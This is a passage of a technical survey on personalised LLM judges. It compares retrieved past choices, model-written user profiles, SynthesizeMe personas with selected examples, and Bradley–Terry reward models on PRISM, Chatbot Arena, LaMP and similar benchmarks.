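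The benefit varied by topic. Adding eight opinions to the demographic fields and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns and from 44% to 57% on views about gender. Accuracy rose by only one point on political views, perhaps because party and ideology already supplied most of the useful information. It fell by one point on automation.

A relevant opinion can also mislead the model. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well, and was next asked whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" did. GPT-3 correctly predicted that they would say it did when given only their demographics and ideology. When the earlier opinion was added, GPT-3 changed its prediction and got the answer wrong. A search would treat the two questions as similar because they have almost the same form, but this person's answer to one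 was a poor guide to the other.

The labels are first-person, so these results are more relevant to judging than most of LaMP. But the past opinions came from surveys on the same topics as the test questions, and someone's views on gun shows and gun safety are likely to be connected. People's choices between chatbot answers may be less consistent from one question to the next. Hwang and colleagues also did not test prompts with another person's opinions, so some of the gain could come from showing the model what survey answers on the topic usually look like.

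### Retrieved choices between chatbot answers

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of retrieval for a personalised judge. One of the methods it tests finds a user's most similar past interactions and shows them to a model judge as examples. The judge then predicts which of two chatbot answers the user preferred. The data came from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and the past interactions never came from the conversation being judged.

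| Past choices in the prompt | PRISM, GPT-OSS 120B | PRISM, Llama 3.3 70B | Arena, GPT-OSS 120B | Arena, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 55.8% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 56.2% | 62.4% | 64.1% |

Retrieval produced almost no improvement. The largest gain in the table is half a point, within the margin of error of about 1.3 points for PRISM. On Arena, a single retrieved choice lowered agreement by almost five points for both judges, and five choices only brought it back to about where it started or slightly below. The margins there are around four points or more, so the size of the drop is uncertain. He and colleagues also found that one example was slightly worse than none, although they picked their examples at random.

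The difference from LaMP probably has several causes. Similar questions may not involve similar choices, as with Tomasz's question about apprenticeships. Many LaMP tasks also depend on the subject of the text, which these retrievers match well, but a preference for short or decisive answers could appear in conversations on any subject. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the retrieved choices with random ones from the same users, so we can't tell from their results whether the search or the examples themselves were at fault.

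The user histories in both datasets are also short. A PRISM participant has at most five other conversations to retrieve from, and the average Arena user in the public release has even fewer. A better retriever could not have found a comparable choice if none of the user's few earlier conversations involved one.

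## Profiles that a model writes from the user's history

A judge that receives retrieved examples has to work out what a person's past choices have in common for every new question. A developer can instead have a model read the history once and write down the pattern it finds. This inferred profile can look like a persona sketch, but it comes from recorded choices.

### The two steps

A profile writer *W* first turns the user's history *H* into text, *z* = *W*(*H*). The judge then uses that text to predict the user's verdict on a new item. The same model can do both jobs with different prompts. The judge has no information about the history beyond *z*, so a preference that the writer missed or misread stays missing or wrong for every later question.

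*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) uses simple prompts. The writer model receives a list of past questions, each with the answer the user chose and the one they rejected, and must summarise the user's preferences concisely. If there is an earlier summary, the model receives that too, with instructions to remove conflicting parts and add what is new. The judge then gets the summary, a new question and two answers, and picks the answer the user would prefer. Updating the summary means the writer model doesn't have to reread the whole history, but a detail that the earlier summary left out is lost unless the user's later choices reveal it again.

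Using a profile can greatly reduce the number of tokens processed. Suppose a history is 27,000 tokens long, about the average for an Amazon customer's reviews in LaMP, and a profile is 500. A judge that reads the full history for each of 100 verdicts processes 2.7 million tokens. Writing the profile once and reading it 100 times takes about 77,000.

### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much useful information survives when a model condenses a rater's history into a value profile, a description of the values that might explain how the person rates things. They call the model that writes the profile an encoder and the model that predicts from it a decoder. They prompt the encoder to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs the rater may have, with beliefs general enough to apply in other situations. The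 encoder may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. One profile, from a dataset about toxic conversations, lists a "high tolerance for offensive language" and a focus on intent over impact.

The researchers divided each person's ratings into two parts. The encoder wrote a profile from one part, and the decoder predicted the ratings in the other. They trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits.

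The researchers never trained the encoder, which was either Gemini 1.5 Pro or one of two smaller Gemma 2 models. For the decoder, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B for each kind of user information: demographic fields, examples, profiles, and none at all. Even the copy with no user information therefore learned what the labels meant and how people usually rated. This means that gains over that copy can't come from examples merely explaining the task, which anybody's examples could do for a prompted judge.

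### Usable information

The decoder gives a probability to every possible rating. Its loss on one case is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the rating that the person actually chose, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Let *L*(∅) be the average loss on held-out ratings without user information, and *L*(*z*) the average loss with a representation *z*. The usable information in *z* is the drop in loss:

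*I*(*z*) = *L*(∅) − *L*(*z*).

The measure is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It covers only the information this decoder can extract from the text, and a better model might extract more. Unlike agreement, it also rises when the probability the decoder gives the right answer increases from 60% to 75%.

The preserved share is the fraction of the usable information in a person's examples that a profile written from them keeps. Suppose the loss is 0.65 nats with no information about the person, 0.55 with the examples and 0.575 with the profile. The examples then provide 0.10 nats of usable information and the profile provides 0.075, so the preserved share is 75%. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 52%, 58% and 56%, respectively, for the person's actual rating. A profile can therefore have a high preserved share even when the examples themselves improve predictions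 only slightly.

### Results on six datasets

The next table gives the usable information in nats, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first four datasets have more than 30,000 ratings each, and the last two have fewer than 10,000.

| Dataset | What the decoder predicted | Demographic fields | Profile | Examples | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Answers to US opinion surveys | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
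| Hate speech | Ratings of online comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | Toxicity ratings of chatbot conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgements of actions | n/a | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas | Opinions on UK political questions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM | The preferred chatbot answer | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

Examples generally contained the most usable information, followed by profiles and then demographic fields. Accuracy on OpinionQA was 52.0% with no information about the user, 60.3% with profiles and 62.3% with examples. In the same order, accuracy was 70.5%, 74.8% and 76.3% on hate speech, and 71.8%, 75.7% and 77.0% on DICES.

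OpinionQA is the exception to the ranking, because demographic fields did slightly better than profiles there. Most of the information in the fields was political. Ideology alone gave 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, income and region each gave 0.002 or less. Combining the fields with the profile gave 0.158 nats, as much as the examples did.

Profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets. The share was highest on ValuePrism, but its "raters" are values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as annotators. A single value is probably easier to sum up in a sentence than a person is, so the other three datasets are a better guide to profiles of people.

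Even their shares may be too high. According to the paper's main text, the encoder read the same examples as the decoder, but according to its reproducibility statement, the encoder read every rating in its part of the data, while the decoder received at most 32 examples, or 16 on DICES. People in DICES gave about 400 ratings each, so an encoder could have read hundreds and still produced a profile less useful than 16 raw examples. A profile was about as useful as eight raw examples on OpinionQA, and as between four and eight on hate speech and DICES.

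PRISM is the only one of the six that tests a personalised judge's actual task, but its 220% result is too noisy to use because it comes from dividing one very small number by an even smaller one. The 95% margin on the loss with profiles was 0.008 nats, nearly as large as all the usable information in the examples. The encoder also had little to compress. Each participant had at most six conversations, and at least two ratings were kept back for testing, which left no more than four choices to work from.

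A profile's usefulness depends heavily on the model that writes it. On hate speech, profiles by the two Gemma models preserved 18% and 33% of the information, compared with 76% for Gemini's. On DICES, predictions based on the Gemma profiles were worse than predictions made with no information. The results also depend on the fine-tuned decoders. Sorensen and colleagues tried decoders that had not been trained on the dataset being tested, and these predicted less well and gave less reliable probabilities. A judge that works from a prompt alone may therefore benefit less from the same profile.

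### Eight ready-made profiles

In a further experiment, Sorensen and colleagues replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones. They took 100 profiles at random and searched among them for a small set that together best fit the training raters. They then assigned each new person the profile from this set that best predicted that person's past ratings.

Eight shared profiles preserved 93% of the information on DICES and 77% on OpinionQA, compared with 71% and 74% for profiles written individually. On hate speech, the shared profiles preserved only 46%. Much of the disagreement in DICES seems to come from differences in how sensitive people are to toxicity in general, and two profiles were enough to preserve 60% of the information there.

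A ready-made profile could beat a personal one because the decoder checks every ready-made candidate against the person's own ratings, while a personal profile goes into the prompt unchecked. Some of what personal profiles lose may therefore come from the encoder's wrong guesses rather than a lack of space. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

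### Spotify's comparison with raw history

In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues at Spotify (2025) compared written profiles with the listening histories behind them, using labels from the listeners themselves. GPT-4.1 wrote profiles of 47 listeners from 90 days of listening. Each profile covers the listener's interests and habits, such as how deeply they engage with episodes, which formats they prefer, and whether they explore widely or specialise.

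Two recommendation systems then each suggested three episodes to every listener. The listeners rated how well the episodes matched their interests, giving 277 ratings in total, and chose the system that suited them better. GPT-4.1 predicted these ratings and choices from either the profile or the full list of shows and episodes. A third judge, which didn't use a large language model, measured how similar the profile's text was to the episode's description.

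| Judge | ROC-AUC for single episodes | Agreement on the better system |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.644 | 66.0% (31 of 47) |
| Raw history | 0.648 | 61.7% (29 of 47) |
| Text similarity | 0.487 | 51.1% (24 of 47) |

(ROC-AUC is the probability that a judge scores an episode the listener liked above one they didn't, counting equal scores as half. Chance is 0.5. The agreement figures count ties as matches.)

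For single episodes, the profile and the raw history were nearly equal. Fabbri and colleagues present the agreement figures as evidence that summarising helps when comparing two systems, but the 4.3-point gap amounts to a difference of two listeners. Even if the judges differed only on those two, chance alone would favour the same judge on both half the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

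The results support the more modest conclusion that a profile can replace a long list of episodes without an obvious loss. They don't show how much the profile or the list helped, because GPT-4.1 never judged the episodes without information about the listener. Participants also received their profiles during the study, and reading them could have shifted their ratings towards what the profiles described.

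Profiles improved with more material. Agreement with the listeners was 51% when the writer used five episodes and 59% when it used 20.

### What a profile leaves out

Raw history did far better than a profile when the judge had to predict exact ratings. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, used Llama 4 Scout both to write profiles and to predict ratings for 500 users of each of two datasets. Each profile had a narrative and a set of instructions on how to rate. These are the average errors on a five-point scale when the judge had no plot summaries:

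| What the judge received | Films (MovieLens) | Books (Goodbooks) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Past ratings | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.91 | 1.04 |

The profile nearly doubled the error, and adding it to the past ratings made the predictions worse. An example profile suggests why. Its narrative vaguely describes "a diverse range of movie preferences" that includes action, adventure, science fiction and drama. Its instructions reserve ratings of 0 and 1 for whole kinds of film, such as those with poor storytelling. If the user rarely rates anything that low, a judge that follows the instructions will often be far off. The past ratings directly show how generously the user rates films.

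This may also explain why Spotify's judges had such similar results. They decided whether an episode was a good fit or which list was better, and errors in using a scale matter less in those decisions. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote better profiles than Llama 4 Scout. The Spotify task is the closer parallel for a judge that chooses between two answers.

The loss had almost no visible effect when Otero and Parapar used the predicted ratings to rank 31 recommendation systems. On MovieLens, the rankings from the profile-based judge had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 to 0.98 with those from the real ratings, depending on the scoring method. As with *PRISM-X*, errors about individuals largely cancelled out in the averages.

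Otero and Parapar suggest that a raw history listing well-known films may lead the judge to rate other well-known films too highly. When they used the judge to fill in missing MovieLens ratings, profiles weakened the link between a system's score and its tendency to recommend popular films. Past ratings alone had a mixed effect. The benefit of profiles didn't carry over to Goodbooks, which contains only popular books.

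### Letting users read and correct a profile

Most of Spotify's participants thought their profile was a reasonable summary, but they were more divided on whether it captured their deeper interests. Some said it left out their favourite hosts or the tone they enjoy, and others found that it emphasised a few weeks of recent listening over older tastes. A listener could fix most of these problems by adding a sentence to the profile.

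Editing a profile only helps if the judge's predictions change in ways that fit the new text. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether predictions fit profiles by asking Gemini to match two profiles to two sets of predicted probabilities. Gemini matched them correctly in 80% of cases on PRISM and in 90% to 96% on the other datasets. The researchers had picked the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so subtler edits may have less predictable effects.

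In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people's corrections to inferences about them improve predictions. In two preregistered experiments, 450 people made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 people made 20 choices between films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences, for example about how much they liked emotional depth in a film. They could keep each inference, remove it, or move it along a five-step scale, which ran from "skip" to "love" for films.

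| Change in accuracy from corrections | Keep or remove | Five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, participants on average preferred the profile that included their corrections, even where the corrections did not improve accuracy. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a profile predicts their choices. The corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a simple statistical model instead of a language-model judge, so the size of the benefit could differ for a judge that reads the corrected text.

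A readable profile also exposes more about the user than a list of past choices, because it states conclusions that a reader would otherwise have to infer from those choices. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want a system to infer their values at all, and suggest letting them write their own profile, for instance through an interview.

### Training the profile writer

The profiles described so far came from models that were prompted, but not trained, to write them. *RLPF* (2024) found that such summaries tended to copy the structure of the input or mention things that weren't in it, such as *The Godfather* when the user's history didn't include the film. It used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the summaries, rewarding those that helped another model predict the user's behaviour. *POPI* (2025) applies the same idea to preferences. It generates several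 summaries for a user, scores each one by a second model's loss on that user's recorded preferences, and trains the first model to make the better summaries more likely.

This kind of training needs labelled examples of the task. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, developed a method called BUMP that needs only the users' histories. It holds back part of each history and scores a profile with two tests:

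- **From profile to history.** A small model reads the profile and ranks one held-back item from the same user among eight items from other people.
- **From history to profile.** The model reads the held-back item and ranks the user's profile among eight profiles of other people.

If the correct option comes in position *r*, the profile scores 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The reward adds the scores from the two tests and subtracts a penalty for excessive length. Without the penalty, the models that write profiles learn to pad them with statements broad enough to fit almost anything.

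If the writer described Tomasz as someone who wants accurate and helpful answers, the description would do badly on the second test, because it fits everyone else's history equally well. In effect, BUMP builds the other-person control into training. A version called BUMP+ makes the tests harder by using profiles of people with similar histories, and held-back items unlike the ones the writer saw.

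Ju and colleagues tested the profiles on LaMP. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B separately with each type of text, so that only the information about the user differed.

| Text about the user | Citation accuracy | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 0.252 |
| 15 most recent items | 80.3% | 0.211 |
| Profile by untrained Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 0.236 |
| Profile by untrained Gemini 3 Pro | 78.5% | 0.222 |
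| Profile by Qwen3 4B, trained on task labels | 79.3% | 0.218 |
| Profile by Qwen3 4B, trained with BUMP | 80.9% | 0.226 |
| Profile by Qwen3 4B, trained with BUMP+ | 80.1% | 0.214 |

A small model trained with or without task labels wrote slightly better profiles than Gemini 3 Pro, but its profiles did not clearly beat raw history. The paper's text says BUMP+ wins on both of these tasks, but in its own figures the 15 recent items do slightly better. On the three tasks that involve writing in the user's style, raw history was best on every measure, since a summary rarely preserves someone's wording. A trained profile is therefore useful mostly because it matches the history at a lower cost per question.

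Raising the limit on profile length from 100 to 400 tokens increased accuracy on citations from 78.5% to 81.3%. For product ratings, raising it beyond 300 tokens did not help.

A judge of chatbot answers might gain less from this training. A model could recognise Tomasz's conversations because they mention joinery, without learning anything about which answers he prefers. The tests would reward knowledge of his taste only if they included his verdicts and used other people's conversations on similar topics.

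### Profiles written for the present question

EpiPersona, by Zhang and colleagues, writes a new description of the user for each question, rather than one fixed profile that has to cover every question. A trained encoder turns each past choice into a list of numbers meant to capture the reason behind it, then replaces the list with the closest entry in a codebook shared by all users. Two people who both like concise answers may get the same entry even if one was asking about work and the other about shopping. A second model reads the user's entries and the new question, then describes what the user is likely to want for that question. The judge receives this description along with the two answers.

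These are the results with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge:

| What the judge received | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| One written profile for all questions | 57.5% | 64.1% |
| Written profile adapted to the question by Qwen3 235B | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| EpiPersona | 59.4% | 66.1% |

An ordinary written profile made little difference on either dataset. Having a large model adapt the profile to the question gave no improvement, although the paper describes the effect as a minor gain. EpiPersona raised agreement by 3.1 points on PRISM, which is more than the margin of error on each figure. Its 1.7-point gain on Arena is well within the margin of error for that dataset.

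The advantage seems to come from the training and the codebook, not from mentioning the question. Removing the codebook lowered agreement on PRISM to 57.6%. But the writer learned from other participants' preferences, so its descriptions could include things that most participants like, which would help a judge that had no such training. Giving the writer another user's codebook entries would show how much of the 3.1-point advantage is specific to the user.

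When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by about four points, compared with 14 to 18 points for two methods that write a single profile. However, the user can read only the final description, and can't check or correct the codebook entries that make up the lasting record.

### Adding a summary to retrieved items

A profile doesn't have to replace the examples. Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, proposed using a summary alongside retrieved items, and *VIBE-Bench* (2026) cites their work as a source for one of its standard baselines, a prompt with a summary of past dialogues. They extended LaMP's formula for the prompt with a summary *s*ᵤ of the user's history:

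*x̄* = *φp*(*x*, *ℛ*(*φq*(*x*), *Pu*, *k*), *s*ᵤ).

The system writes the summary in advance and stores it, so it adds almost no delay when the user asks something.

The instructions for the summary depend on the task. For citations, the model writing the summary describes the researcher's interests. For product ratings, it states only the scores the customer most often gives in positive and negative reviews, which is the kind of information the film profiles lost.

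Richardson and colleagues used the same small model as the original LaMP study. The model had room for 512 tokens, so at most four retrieved items fit for some tasks. They replaced three of these items with a summary.

| What the prompt contained | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|
| No history | 51.6% |
| One retrieved item | 65.0% |
| Four retrieved items | 70.9% |
| Summary by GPT-3.5 | 73.8% |
| Summary and one retrieved item | 74.3% |

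The summary alone beat four retrieved papers, and adding a paper to it gained only another half point. A researcher's field is easy to state in a few sentences, and GPT-3.5 could process far more of the history than the small model could. With more room in the prompt, the retrieved papers might have done as well.

Adding a summary by Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter model, to one retrieved review reduced the average error in predicting product ratings from 0.284 to 0.277 stars. Four reviews without a summary gave an error of 0.280, which is not significantly different. For news headlines, four retrieved examples worked better than a summary and one example, even though the model writing the summary was prompted for a specific template of the journalist's style.

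## A written profile combined with selected examples

An inferred profile can be wrong, and a few examples can be uninformative. SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, checks a written persona and examples against choices the user has already made, then gives both to the judge. It works entirely through the prompt, so developers can use it with models they can't retrain.

### How SynthesizeMe builds the prompt

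The method needs only a user's past choices between pairs of answers, typically 5 to 15 of them. It uses the earlier choices for training and holds back some later ones for validation. It then takes four steps:

1. A model reads a question and two answers from the training choices, with no information about the user. It speculates about what this person might like and predicts their choice. The method discards every explanation that led to a wrong prediction.
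2. The method repeats this ten times with random subsets of the training choices. It puts each set of surviving explanations into a judge's prompt and keeps the set that best predicts the validation choices.
3. The model writes a persona from those explanations and choices.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model predicts the training choices again. The method forms ten sets of correctly predicted examples and keeps the set that gives the highest validation accuracy.

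The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples.

Suppose the model guesses that Tomasz Wrona likes definite answers. That explanation would correctly predict his choice about the loan to his nephew, so it would pass the first step. But "he dislikes long texts" would predict the same choice, so it would pass too. If the validation choices included his choice about the speed limit, where he preferred the longer answer, that choice would count against the second explanation.

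This check is weak when there are few choices. Ryan and colleagues used the first half of each user's data for training, the next fifth for validation and the rest for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user had seven pairs, which leaves one or two for validation. Even if ten sets of explanations all gave random predictions, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got both of two validation choices right. With four validation choices, about the number for a median PRISM user, the chance that at least one got all four right would still be 48%.

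Ryan and colleagues also improved the instructions for writing personas with an automatic search, which tries different instructions and sample personas on one group of users. The best combination can be reused for new users. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search selected instructions to imagine being a detective who must build a persona to solve a mysterious case.

### The contested pairs in PersonalRewardBench

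Ryan and colleagues tested the method on their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, which keeps only a small part of the original data.

| Filter | Arena pairs | Arena users | PRISM pairs | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has at least five pairs | 10,092 | 1,004 | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| Question is open to personal taste | 3,927 | 353 | 26,663 | 734 |
| Model judges disagree | 1,338 | 131 | 16,705 | 723 |

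For the second filter, GPT-4o-mini decided whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. Its decisions matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time. For the third, five models judged each pair with the answers in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

The third filter explains why scores on this benchmark are often between 50% and 60%. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs. The five models agree on 60 pairs, and the judge is right on 48 of those. Removing them leaves 40 pairs, of which the judge gets 22 right, so its score falls from 70% to 55%. Llama 3.3 70B was both one of the five models and the largest judge in the main experiment, so the filter removed many pairs that were easy for it.

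### Results for the 70B judge

The main experiment used 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM users for testing. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% margins of error:

| Information about the user | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.35% ± 1.24 | 56.69% ± 4.05 |
| Demographic fields | 53.89% ± 1.24 | n/a |
| Memory notes | 54.20% ± 1.24 | 57.57% ± 4.05 |
| Persona | 53.84% ± 1.25 | 53.70% ± 4.05 |
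| Selected examples | 57.76% ± 1.25 | 61.97% ± 3.96 |
| Persona and selected examples | 56.99% ± 1.25 | 61.97% ± 3.96 |

(The memory notes imitate ChatGPT's memory feature. A model writes up to five observations about the user after each past conversation, and the judge receives all of them.)

On PRISM, the selected examples raised agreement by 3.4 points, and the intervals with and without them don't overlap. Demographic fields, memory notes and the persona each changed the unconditioned judge's agreement by about half a point or less, so none had a detectable effect. Adding the persona to the examples lowered agreement by 0.8 points, which is also within the margin of error.

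The Arena gain is larger, at 5.3 points, but less certain. The intervals are 52.6% to 60.7% for the unconditioned judge and 58.0% to 65.9% for the judge given examples. They overlap, but the gain could still be real, especially as the judge saw the same pairs each time. However, the percentages imply only 284 test pairs, each judged in both orders, so the gain amounts to 30 of 568 verdicts. The two verdicts on each pair are not independent, which probably makes the published margins too narrow.

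Ryan and colleagues report the Arena gain as 4.4 points because they compare SynthesizeMe with the memory notes, the best of the other prompts. They did not run the other-person control, so part of the gain may not be specific to the user.

### Why the persona added little

The personas tend to be vague. Llama 3.3 70B described one PRISM participant as someone who values "helpfulness, informativeness, and engagement", which would fit almost anyone. Llama 3.2 3B inferred from the same participant's choices that they preferred comprehensive discussions, while Llama 3.1 8B inferred that they preferred direct answers to elaborate ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a more specific persona, noting that the participant preferred a recipe that began immediately to one with a chatty introduction.

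Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona strongly matched what a PRISM participant had written about the AI they wanted. Personas written by the 70B model matched the right person's statement 56.1% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but most of the matches would have occurred with a random person's statement too.

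A different profile may also leave most verdicts unchanged. To create training data, Li and colleagues had a model predict PRISM users' preferences from two kinds of profile. Both kinds led to the same prediction in 87.2% of pairs.

Examples can capture preferences that are hard to put into words. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), users described their tastes in interface design before comparing any designs. A judge given these descriptions did worse than a model that learned from other people's judgements and a few of the user's own choices. The researchers suggest that some of these tastes may be tacit, and that choosing between two designs forces trade-offs that a description can avoid. The two methods differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

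### Results for other judges

Smaller models did not show the same pattern.

| Information about the user | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.23% | 53.70% | 51.65% | 52.80% |
| Demographic fields | n/a | n/a | 54.95% | 54.06% |
| Persona | 50.88% | 57.39% | 51.12% | 53.66% |
| Selected examples | 53.17% | 55.11% | 51.70% | 54.93% |
| Both | 52.46% | 57.92% | 51.52% | 53.30% |
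| Persona, with the 70B model's instructions | 54.75% | 59.15% | 52.21% | 54.95% |
| Both, with the 70B model's instructions | 54.75% | 61.62% | 52.09% | 55.24% |

(The last two rows use persona-writing instructions that the automatic search found for the 70B model.)

For the 3B model on PRISM, demographic fields beat every version of SynthesizeMe by at least 2.7 points. A model this small may be unable to find a pattern in several long examples, while a list of attributes is short and easy to read. For the 8B model on Arena, the persona beat the examples by 2.3 points, although this is within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues state that the winning version always included examples, but for the 3B model on PRISM, the persona alone did slightly better than the persona with examples.

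SynthesizeMe also raised agreement in other families of models. With three Qwen3 models, tested five times each, agreement rose in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and three of those gains were statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini gained 1.9 points on Arena and 2.8 on PRISM.

With a persona and examples, the Gemini 2.5 models' agreement rose on PRISM but fell on Arena, from 67.25% to 66.73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 68.13% to 66.37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are single runs, and the larger drop amounts to ten verdicts. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the models on the public Arena data, which would give the judge without user information an unusual advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro with no user information scored six points higher on Arena than Llama 3.3 70B with a persona and examples, so using a better model can improve agreement more than describing the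 user does.

A developer can build the prompt with one model and use it with another. In the transfer tests on PRISM, agreement depended mainly on the model that gave the verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini benefited even from prompts built by Llama 3.2 3B. This matters because building a prompt takes a lot of computation. For a median PRISM user, the ten trials in each of the two selection steps could require about 300 predictions before the judge gives its first verdict.

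### More choices per user

Agreement on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice available to SynthesizeMe, between 2 and 15 choices. The 70B judge already did better with five choices than with none. He et al. found that agreement barely changed beyond four examples, but they selected examples at random and didn't add a persona.

The estimate of 0.8 points has a weakness because Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with *N* choices only for users who had at least *N*. The results for 15 choices therefore come from fewer, more active users than the results for two, and these users might be easier to predict.

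PRISM showed no comparable improvement. Ryan and colleagues think this is because participants had at most six conversations, so extra choices often came from the same conversation. If Tomasz compares four answers to one question, the six resulting pairs contain much less information than six choices about different subjects. The number of separate conversations may therefore predict a history's usefulness better than the number of pairs does.

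### Reward models trained on everyone's choices

A developer with thousands of choices from many users can train a reward model instead. Ryan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B to

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The reward model receives no information about who made each choice, so it scores a response the same way for every user.

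| Judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted Llama judge, with user information | 57.76% | 61.97% |
| 3B reward model, without user information | 61.66% | 69.01% |
| 8B reward model, without user information | 64.29% | 68.31% |
| 70B reward model, without user information | 63.50% | 71.48% |

Even the 3B reward model beat every prompted Llama judge, including the 70B one with its best conditioning. Adding personas to the 70B reward model's training and test inputs raised its agreement to 64.03% on PRISM and 72.18% on Arena, but both gains were well within the margins of error. Personas lowered the 8B model's agreement on PRISM by 1.2 points.

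The filter selected pairs on which five models disagreed, but most people may still prefer the same answer. Without user information, the reward model can at best match the most popular choice, so its 71% on Arena suggests that a large majority would often agree on these pairs. The prompted judges were missing tastes that users shared, as well as what made each user different.

A reward model's advantage over a prompted judge depends on suitable training data. Ryan and colleagues trained on the unfiltered datasets, with about 43,500 entries for PRISM and 23,000 for Arena, including earlier choices by the test users. In the EpiPersona study, Zhang and colleagues excluded the test users from training, and their Bradley–Terry models reached only 57% on PRISM and 52% to 54% on Arena. The two studies may also have used different amounts of training data. For a new service with few recorded choices,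 a reward model may not beat a prompted judge.

### Two reruns from 2026

Two papers from other teams, EpiPersona and P-GenRM, have since tested SynthesizeMe on the same benchmark. P-GenRM is a judge trained to write its own scoring criteria for each user.

| Study and judge | PRISM, none | PRISM, SynthesizeMe | Arena, none | Arena, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, Llama 3.1 70B | 54.02% | 58.19% | 57.02% | 63.14% |
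| P-GenRM, Qwen3 8B | 55.01% | 56.33% | 61.82% | 62.57% |
| P-GenRM, o3 | 56.34% | 58.49% | 64.47% | 67.73% |
| EpiPersona, Llama 3.3 70B | 55.90% | 57.67% | 64.18% | 64.39% |
| EpiPersona, GPT-OSS 120B | 56.30% | 57.24% | 64.36% | 64.89% |

(The SynthesizeMe figures from EpiPersona are for personas that GPT-OSS 120B wrote.)

SynthesizeMe helped in every row, but the gains on Arena range from 0.2 to 6.1 points. Much of this variation seems to come from how well the judge scores without user information. On Arena, Llama 3.3 70B's score without it was 56.69% in the original study and 64.18% in the EpiPersona study. That 7.5-point difference is larger than SynthesizeMe's gain in either study. With SynthesizeMe, the two scores are much closer, at 61.97% and 64.39%. A poor basic prompt may leave more errors for the examples to correct, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has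 learned more about the user.

The P-GenRM study comes closest to testing whether selecting examples and writing a persona are worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe with a prompt containing randomly chosen items from the user's history. On Arena, SynthesizeMe scored 2.5 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 points higher with the 70B version. On PRISM, it scored 1.5 points lower with the 8B model and 1.1 points higher with the 70B model. The standard errors are about two points on Arena and half a point to nearly a point on PRISM, so the evidence that the extra steps help is modest.

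A fixed persona also works less well on new subjects. In the EpiPersona study, SynthesizeMe was one of the two single-profile methods whose accuracy dropped sharply when the subject changed. P-GenRM instead infers the user's likely preferences for the present question, turns them into weighted criteria and scores both answers. With this procedure used only as a prompt, o3 reached 69.14% on Arena and 63.87% on PRISM. The PRISM score is about the same as those of the unpersonalised reward models in the same study (63.27% and 63.44%). The prompt could also include preferences that PRISM participants had stated themselves, so the gain may not come from their choices alone.

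Stated preferences and an inferred persona seem to complement each other. In the P-GenRM team's separate test of o3 on a sample of PRISM, agreement was 64.0% with only a persona the model inferred. Agreement rose to 66.2% with the addition of the participant's wishes for AI behaviour and the importance they gave to various qualities.

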